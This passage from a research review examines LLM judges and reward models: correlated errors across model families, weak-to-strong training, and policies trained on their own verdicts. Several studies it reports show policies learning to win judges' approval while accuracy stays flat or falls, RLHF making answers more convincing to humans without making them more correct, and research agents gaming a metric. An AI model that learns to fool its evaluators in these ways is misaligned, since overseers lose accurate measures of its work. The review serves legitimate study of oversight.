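General leniency could also explain a high false-positive rate on a model's own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this with questions about medical images. Six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given, without being told which model wrote it. After controlling for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, all six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The cause could be shared gaps in knowledge or a familiar style of answer.

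The evidence for whole model families is less clear. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, logic and factual recall. Among instruction-trained models, those that solved the tasks better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Filtering answers with a judge also helped most when the judge came from another family.

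Two other differences could produce part of this pattern. Recent reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem (Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs), so a second check by the same model has fewer errors left to catch. Models from the same family as a strong judge are also often strong, which makes their remaining errors harder for any judge to spot. For example, in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did worst at catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, although GPT-5 comes from a different company.

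### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Changing to a reward model from another family helps only if its mistakes differ from the policy's. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, both on MMLU-Pro and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend. In training, a strong model also gained less from a weak supervisor's labels when the two made similar mistakes.

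Kim and colleagues confirmed the trend with a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, HELM. On HELM, this rate was about 13 percentage points higher for two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average than it was for two average models. Coming from the same company raised the rate by only two points.

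More recent models show the pattern too, though not everywhere. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose between pairs of answers, some from *RewardBench 2* and some from a safety dataset, and measured the correlation between the judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide.

| Judges | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Error correlation | Safety: accuracy | Error correlation |
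|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The models in the last group come from three companies, yet they shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did. On the safety pairs, however, the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the small open models. Hossain and colleagues also trained three small models with reinforcement learning to see whether it makes their errors more alike. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

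Wrong labels in the benchmarks may account for some of the high correlations among strong judges, because every judge that answers a mislabeled question correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and two judges each make genuine errors on 5% of the questions, independently of each other. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. If the judges made genuine errors on 35% of the questions, the same wrong labels would produce a correlation of only 0.01.

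Bad labels can therefore make judges seem to become more alike as they improve. Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation among small open judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But bad labels should matter least for weak judges, so the test offers little reassurance about the 0.56. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question with ten options on which all 37 models tested gave the same "wrong" answer. This could be a shared mistake or an error in the answer key. Bad labels are a less serious problem for the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because the models on that leaderboard still made many genuine errors.

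### Reward models that begin from the same weights

Most of these experiments used prompted judges. Reward models are also trained on preference labels, which might remove some of what they share with related models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined this with T5, an early Google language model. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common corpus. They then trained five reward models from each copy, using different seeds but the same preference data.

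All 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but they differed when choosing the best answer from a large batch. When reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the model that chose an answer rated that answer more highly than models from other runs did, which suggests that models from the same run shared some overestimates.

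Combining reward models worked better when their pretraining differed. In summarisation at the largest model size, the summaries a single reward model chose beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same labels decided which summary won, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' faults. A separate prompted judge also favoured the summaries chosen by the models from different pretraining runs.

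But the mixture still failed when all its members overrated the same feature. Policies trained to be helpful began writing about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Policies rewarded for factual summaries learned to avoid errors in numbers by leaving numbers out. The reward models had the same architecture, text corpus and labels, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the shared faults. It does show that differences caused by the pretraining seed alone can persist after training on preference labels.

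Christian and colleagues traced one such effect back to the base model. In the ten leading reward models they studied, the choice between Llama and Gemma accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently two reward models ranked the words in their vocabulary. To see whether this difference existed before preference training, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for an ideally trained policy gives

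$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

which is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The constant $c(x)$ doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked at the top of this implicit reward and "Love" almost at the bottom, with less weight given to words that neither model was likely to produce. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap usually grew with model size. The base models' probabilities showed the same broader leanings before any instruction training.

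A developer could notice this difference by comparing a Llama reward model with a Gemma one. It would be harder to see if the policy and the reward model were both built on Llama, because both would start with the same leaning and the reward model would be unlikely to penalise it. The reward can therefore favour a leaning that no annotator asked for.

### Helping the training while hiding the error

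Developers may not want to give up a shared lineage between the reward model and the policy, because *RewardBench 2* found that training with a reward model from a different lineage often failed to improve the policy. This failure was specific to training. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers written by the same Tulu policy, their benchmark scores predicted the quality of their choices well (correlation 0.87). Reward models from other lineages fitted this relationship too.

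PPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, while picking from a batch leaves the policy unchanged. A reward model that began from the policy's own weights may stay accurate for longer as the policy's answers change. It may also respond to features that the policy already represents and can easily adjust. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Besides the mismatch in lineage, training also went badly when the reward model had learned from different prompts from those used in PPO. Weakening the penalty for straying from the starting policy didn't close the gap.

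Training with a reward model can raise average accuracy while making shared mistakes more common. Suppose a policy is 70% accurate on 900 questions that its reward model can judge, and 40% accurate on 100 questions in a shared blind spot. Suppose training then raises accuracy on the 900 to 78% and lowers it on the 100 to 20%. Overall accuracy rises from 67% to about 72%, so the training looks successful even though accuracy in the blind spot has halved. If the developer measures progress with another model from the same family, even the wrong answers in the blind spot may look like improvements.

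*RewardBench 2* compared the policies by their average score over nine tasks, which can't reveal a loss of this kind. To find one, a developer would need to take the questions that the policy and reward model both get wrong, and score the policy's answers to them against known answers before and after training. The developer could then keep the closely related reward model for training and use something else to check the result.

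### How much of the error belongs to the family

Kim and colleagues provide the most useful estimate because their analysis separates the effects of company and architecture from agreement among models in general. On the larger leaderboard, when two average models from different companies and with different architectures were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 39.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6.

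Two models that share both a company and an architecture make the same mistakes about 41 points more often than chance would predict, and 27 of those points also occur between unrelated models. Roughly a third of this excess is therefore specific to the model family, and two thirds is common to language models in general. On HELM, the company effect was smaller, at 2.2 points, but that analysis did not measure architecture separately.

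The division is approximate because companies don't always disclose how their models are related. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If other pairs have hidden connections, some of the error that appears general is family error.

Some of the general error also comes from the questions, because a wrong option can be so tempting that people would choose it too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes this partly to attractive wrong options. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

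Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate difficulty from other causes of shared mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were logically related, and 100 people had labelled each pair. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The panel's accuracy was 22 points below what independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. Grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them explained only 7% of this shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. In about half of the unanimous errors, the models labelled a pair a contradiction when most people did not, a shared leaning that difficulty alone wouldn't produce.

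Hossain and colleagues found no consistent effect of model family on shared errors. The error correlation was 0.08 lower within families than between them on *RewardBench 2*, but 0.19 higher on another preference dataset. However, their main panel used five small models, each with two kinds of prompt, so "within a family" meant the same model prompted in two ways. Among the six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family. This is a better comparison, but it covers only one family.

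Errors are much more similar when the same model judges again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 verdicts, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Asking the same judge several times therefore removes few of its mistakes. Adding a much weaker judge introduces different mistakes, but also more of them. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07. Yet a majority vote of 11 models from both groups was less accurate (91.5%) than a vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (93.3%).

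As the critics say, a policy and a reward model from the same family share mistakes, but using a reward model from another family would not remove most of them. On the larger leaderboard, when both models get a question wrong, a typical reward model from the policy's family is estimated to choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time, compared with about 40% for one from an unrelated family. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure the equivalent for jokes, which would be how often two models misjudge the same audience in the same way.

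## Training with evaluators weaker or stronger than the model

Mistakes shared by a policy and its evaluator would limit preference training most if the policy could never learn to be right where the evaluator is wrong. Weak-to-strong training tests something close to this by training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. Researchers then compare the stronger model's answers with the correct ones to see whether it repeats the weaker model's mistakes or becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

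### Students that surpass their teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the original experiments at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model from the GPT-4 family on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model from the same family on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to show how well it could do without those mistakes.

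Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70%, and the same student model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that copied all its teacher's answers would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
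|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last row is ordinary reward modelling, where recovery was weakest. If a weak reward model predicted 60% of human choices and the ceiling was 70%, a typical student would reach only 61%. Burns and colleagues did not establish why. Perhaps pretraining teaches a large model what a positive review looks like, but not what a particular group of raters wants from a chatbot. Training the student first on the text of the answers, without the human choices, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training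 at the best moment as well brought recovery to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the true labels.

Students can surpass their teachers because some of a teacher's errors are hard to imitate. If the student cannot detect a pattern in the errors, the rule behind the correct labels is easiest to learn. Larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller students did. But students also learned some errors. In reward modelling, when the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, an extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

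A simple piece of geometry shows what the student has to bring. Let $t$ be the truth, $w$ the weak teacher's predictions and $s$ the student's, and measure distance by squared error. Suppose that the student can express the truth, that any blend of two functions it can express is also available to it, and that it finds the available function closest to its teacher's predictions. Then

$$\lVert s-t \rVert^2 \le \lVert w-t \rVert^2 - \lVert s-w \rVert^2.$$

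The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities. It also finds that the main limits come from the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long on weak labels.

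The condition that the student can express the truth matters most for the critics' argument. A weak teacher can draw out knowledge that the student has and the teacher lacks, but the inequality gives no guarantee where both lack it. The experiments also count against a strong reading of the critics' second premise. Teacher and student shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, yet the larger student had learned things from that dataset that the smaller teacher had not.

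Burns and colleagues trained their students on a fixed set of labels and left out the reinforcement learning step, in which a policy can search for answers that its reward model overrates. They also warned that pretraining text probably contained versions of many of the tasks, which would make the students' knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

Later work reports much higher recovery. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion on a chat dataset. Two researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. However, Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and The Decoder's news article *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* states in its headline that the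 results "vanished in production". The 97% is best read as what intensive search can achieve on one dataset.

### Teachers that make different mistakes

A student may gain more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel and colleagues tested this with four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, for a total of 180 runs. Their CAPA measure counts matching answers beyond those expected by chance.

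| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

These averages correspond to a recovery of about 46%. The "weak" teachers were smaller than their students but started out more accurate, because they had already been trained on the task. This resembles preference training in which a small reward model trained on human labels scores a larger policy that was not trained on them.

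Students gained more on tasks where their answers had differed more from the teacher's before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation arises because a student far behind its teacher tends to differ from it more and also has more to gain. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues claim only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

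Goel and colleagues also looked at questions where the teacher disagreed with the student trained on true labels. Where only the teacher was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it had not simply copied the teacher. Where only the teacher was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passing from the teacher. The 42.2% probably overstates the transfer, because two training runs of the same model differ on borderline questions, and a second student trained on true labels would also have got some of these right.

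### Labels for easy problems, scores for hard ones

Human labels may be reliable up to a certain difficulty and unavailable beyond it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) imitated this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained both the policy and the reward model only on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used the reward model to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. Their main reward models judged each step of a solution. A hard solution often consists of familiar steps, such as expanding a bracket or solving a quadratic, so a model that has only seen easy problems can still judge many of these steps correctly.

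In a similar programming experiment, the reward model's usefulness changed with problem difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick one of 16 programs written by the policy.

| Problems | One attempt correct | Reward model's pick correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
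| Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

When the candidates included a correct program, the reward model picked one about 68% of the time on introductory problems, 58% on interview problems and 38% on competition problems. It became less reliable as the problems became less like those it had labels for. On interview problems, its picks were still correct twice as often as single attempts, but on the 100 competition problems, they solved only one more than single attempts did, which could easily be chance.

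Sun and colleagues also used their mathematics reward models in reinforcement learning, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and two sources of training solutions. The table gives accuracy on easy and hard test problems after PPO training.

| Reward | First source: easy | Hard | Second source: easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Answer key, easy problems only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
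| Answer key on easy problems, reward model on all | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Answer key on all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, and training raised the total number solved by seven with the first source and three with the second. Compared with training on easy problems and their answer key, using the reward model added two hard problems in each case, which is far too few to distinguish from chance.

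The result also depended on the training method. With the second source, repeated rounds of DPO on easy problems raised accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%, but including hard problems scored by the reward model lowered it to 10.7%. Scoring the hard problems with the answer key did no better, which suggests that the policy struggled to learn from problems it almost never solved, however they were scored. Sun and colleagues chose which version of each policy to report by its accuracy on held-out problems from all five levels, so the true answers to some hard problems influenced the results, though no policy trained on those answers in the easy-to-hard runs.

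A 7-billion-parameter reward model improved the selection of answers from a 34-billion-parameter policy. Sun and colleagues describe a larger benefit when the reward model was larger than the policy.

### A large judge and a small policy

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a judge more capable than the policy it trains. The judge is built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and the policy is a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. The judge reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing a reference answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor average its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust them with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They aim to calibrate the scores so that about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct.

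The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce solutions like those that score above the group's average. The table shows the policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems after training on either a broad set of problems or only 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts.

| Reward | Broad set, 100 steps | Hard set, 50 steps |
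|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Judge without the special training | 75.5% | – |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus the judge's partial credit | – | 75.7% |

On the broad set, the judge trained the policy as well as the answer key did. The random-reward run shows that the gain did not come only from running reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, which earlier work had found could raise scores even with meaningless rewards. The judge and policy come from the same model family, which did not prevent a large overall gain, but the average could still hide a loss on questions where both make the same mistakes.

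The judge gave a weaker training signal on the hard set. Only 17% of the policy's answers were correct, but the judge gave them an average probability of 28% of being correct. Overrating every answer by the same 11 points would have done no harm, because training subtracts the group's average reward. The more serious problem was that the judge separated right answers from wrong ones less sharply than the answer key. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, instead of 1 and 0. Some of that 0.41 was deliberate, because the reward on the hard set also gave wrong solutions credit for the sound steps before their first error.

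With a threshold of one half, the judge accepted 65% of correct answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones on the hard set. Out of 100 attempts, it would accept about 11 of the 17 correct answers and about 8 of the 83 wrong ones, so about four in ten accepted answers would be wrong.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the labelled answers used for calibration, which were of mixed difficulty, and propose recalibrating with about a hundred hard ones. This would correct the average, but it can't change the order in which the judge ranks answers, and the ranking was also worse on the hard set. The chance that the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one was 0.956 on the broad set and 0.89 on the hard set.

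The judge was similarly overconfident in subjects where it lacked information. Among answers that it scored above 0.9 before calibration, 87% to 94% were correct in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% in programming and 76% in graduate-level science. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge's inability to run code and to science questions that require knowledge that a model of this size lacks.

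The researchers are cautious about comparing the rewards because each had only one training run, with one small policy and only mathematics problems. The shortfall of 1.2 points on the hard set was not statistically significant, and repeated evaluations of the same policy could differ by about a point. They still consider the shortfall real because accuracy on the training problems was also lower, at 19.6% compared with 23.0%. The policy was still improving when the run ended, so more training might have narrowed the gap. They also acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from training a weak policy with a strong judge, and their experiment can't show what would happen with a policy as capable as the judge. The researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

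Size was not the only source of the judge's advantage. In a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on step labels scored 0.722, where 1 is perfect. A prompted judge with 27 billion parameters scored 0.682, so training on labels for the right task more than made up for a fourfold difference in size. Agnihotri and Kapoor's version of that judge scored 0.772.

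### When the weak evaluator is a person

Preference labels come from people, who may not have the time or knowledge to check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) claims that, in such cases, ordinary preference training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. The models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. People working under time limits judged answers from before and after training, and the researchers compared these judgments with the true labels. After training, the models persuaded people more often that their answers were correct, but they did no better at the tasks.

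On programming tasks, the trained policy wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators devised. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. The study describes this as an unintended result of standard practice, unlike the results of experiments that deliberately use an easily gamed reward.

Other researchers later examined the released code and disputed that the practice was standard. In the story task, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story during training, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the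 time.

They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer policy model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. This time the reward and the true accuracy rose together. When they again left out part of the stories in the new set-up, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall during training as it had before. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but the original decline must also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

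The re-examination repeated only one of the experiments and did not include human evaluators. The researchers found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short. They did not retrain the policy, and they doubted that such faults explained most of the effect. The reward in that task came from the two easiest tests for each problem, so the result is better evidence about incomplete tests than about human preference labels.

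The study's defence is that many developers shorten inputs, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to read a long source. This is a reasonable defence of the weak evaluator, but a less convincing reason to withhold the story from the policy, which would normally have the document that a user asks about.

These faults make the story experiment poor evidence about ordinary preference training, but it does illustrate the critics' argument. Neither the policy nor the reward model had the information needed to tell which answer was right, and training improved the arguments but not the accuracy of the answers. When both had the story, training on human preferences made the answers more accurate.

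## Training a model on its own verdicts in arithmetic and code

When a language model grades its own answers, the policy and the judge have the same gaps in knowledge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts using questions with known answers. This is the most direct test so far of what happens when a policy learns from a judge that knows no more than it does.

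### The loop and the hidden check

In each of two rounds, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, which were grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. It also graded the answers, without a reference answer. Its instructions were to act as a strict grader, solve the problem independently and return a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or more meant acceptance. Zhou then paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and used DPO to make the accepted one more likely.

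Zhou withheld the correct answers from the judge and from training, and used them for a separate check on 1,319 test questions that compared the final number in each answer with the answer key. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% during training, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have thought the model had improved greatly.

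An accuracy of 20% is very low for a model of this kind on grade-school arithmetic. Zhou had switched off the model's extended reasoning and prompted it to return only a final answer and its working in a fixed format. With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the same problems. The judge therefore accepted hundreds of wrong answers to questions it could solve. This shows a failure to apply knowledge the model has, which is closer to the elicitation view than to the critics' argument.

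### Two ways to raise the pass rate

Call the share of all answers that the judge accepts its pass rate, $P$. If the policy's accuracy is $a$, the judge's true-positive rate is $t$ and its false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$P = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the true-positive rate was about 0.964. Right answers contributed $0.209 \times 0.964 \approx 0.201$ to the pass rate and wrong answers contributed $0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.515$, for a total of 0.716. Roughly seven in ten accepted answers were therefore wrong.

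The formula also shows why training went the way it did. The policy can raise its pass rate by getting more answers right, and each percentage point of accuracy adds $t - f = 0.313$ points. It can also make its wrong answers more convincing, and each percentage point on the false-positive rate adds $1 - a = 0.791$ points, about two and a half times as much. Making wrong answers more convincing may well be easier to learn, too. At the end of training, the pass rate was 0.94 and accuracy was 0.20, so the judge must have accepted at least 92.5% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one.

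*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same formula to analyse training with unreliable rewards. It studies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards each according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. The average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is then

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}.$$

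With the error rates of Zhou's untrained judge, this comes to about 0.69, compared with 2.46 for a perfect judge. Zhou used DPO, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the policy should have improved slowly. This assumes the judge's error rates stay fixed as the policy changes, but in Zhou's experiment the difference between the two rates fell to about 0.06, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

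The starting difference of 0.313 may also overstate the judge's ability, because it pools easy and hard questions. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge could accept more right answers than wrong ones without looking at the answers, just by accepting any answer to a question that looks easy, since right answers are more common on easy questions. Such a judge is useless for training, which compares answers to the same question. When they compared only answers to the same factual question, the probability that Claude Sonnet ranked a right answer above a wrong one dropped from 0.855 to 0.735.

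### Why capable policies show a smaller gap

Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate shows how much the judge overstates the policy's performance:

$$P - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1-a.$$

Only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate, so the gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and the trained policy reached 74. A policy that solves 93% of the questions can have a gap of at most 7 points, however bad its judge is. This is why a capable policy on an easy task seems safe to train on its own verdicts, even though the judge may accept all of its remaining mistakes.

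The gap between pass rate and accuracy can also be small because the judge's errors happen to cancel out. If a policy is right half the time and its judge passes half the answers at random, the pass rate and accuracy are both 50% and the gap is zero.

Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3 on a sample of 128 test questions, again with reasoning switched off.

| Policy and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after (points) | Largest possible gap |
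|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| 14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The largest model had the smallest gap, but it also had the fewest wrong answers that it could mark as correct. Relative to the largest possible gap, the three bigger models all had larger gaps than the smallest model.

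### Rewards from the answer key

When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with rewards from the answer key, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the pass rate did not inflate. The inflation therefore came from the judge's rewards, not from DPO. But three points is a small gain for perfect rewards, so accuracy stayed flat mainly for other reasons, probably the short training and the restrictive answer format.

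Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, removed the format restriction and trained for longer. Two small Qwen 2.5 policies wrote full solutions to GSM8K problems, and separate judges, kept fixed during training, gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each final answer was correct. The table shows some of the results on 200 test problems after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy: before | After | Judge accepted: before | After |
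|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| 0.5B | Answer key | 33% | 32% | – | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| 1.5B | Answer key | 61% | 65% | – | – |

With the weakest judge in the table, the smaller policy lost most of its ability to solve the problems, while the share of its answers that the judge approved rose to nearly 100%. On a bigger test of 500 problems, rewards from the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards failed to produce an improvement that was possible. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges.

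The wrong solutions that the judge accepted looked like ordinary work. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82. That model can easily add three numbers, but it had to give its verdict in a single word, without writing out the addition first.

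Larger judges accepted fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones from the same family, but size predicted this poorly across families. With the 0.5B policy, training raised the judge's false-positive rate by 37% of the gap between its original value and 100% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 67% for Llama 3.1 8B and 85% for OLMo 2 7B. Wang ran only two to four repetitions of each combination, and discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, computed the statistics and drafted the paper.

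### Judges from other families

Other judges also accepted many of the trained policy's wrong answers, which suggests that the policy had not merely learned the quirks of its own judge. Zhou had other models grade the answers again without any retraining. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it, while Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% and 92%. Qwen3-14B, which is from the policy's own family but three and a half times its size, accepted 77% of the wrong answers from after training.

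When Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, they still passed 55% of the wrong ones in one run and an average of 65% over three. Zhou calls this a shared blind spot, and the judges did agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In the 55% run, independent judges with the same false-positive rates would have passed 47%. Most of the failure would therefore have happened without a shared blind spot, because all three judges were too lenient. The strictest accepted 57% of the wrong answers on its own, so adding the other two caught few more.

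Using other judges as the training reward didn't solve the problem either. A Qwen policy trained against the Llama judge ended with a gap of about 40 points between pass rate and accuracy. When all three judges had to approve an answer before it earned a reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73% during training. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers at the start and 85% by the end. The policy had learned something that convinces language models in general. The ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* failed in a similar way when all their members overrated the same feature.

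When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, its pass rate rose in only three of five runs. In those three, it rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy.

### The same pattern in code

Zhou left reasoning on in the programming experiments, which makes them a useful check on the main result. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. Instead of training the model, Zhou picked the program that the judge rated highest for each problem, which also favors programs the judge overrates.

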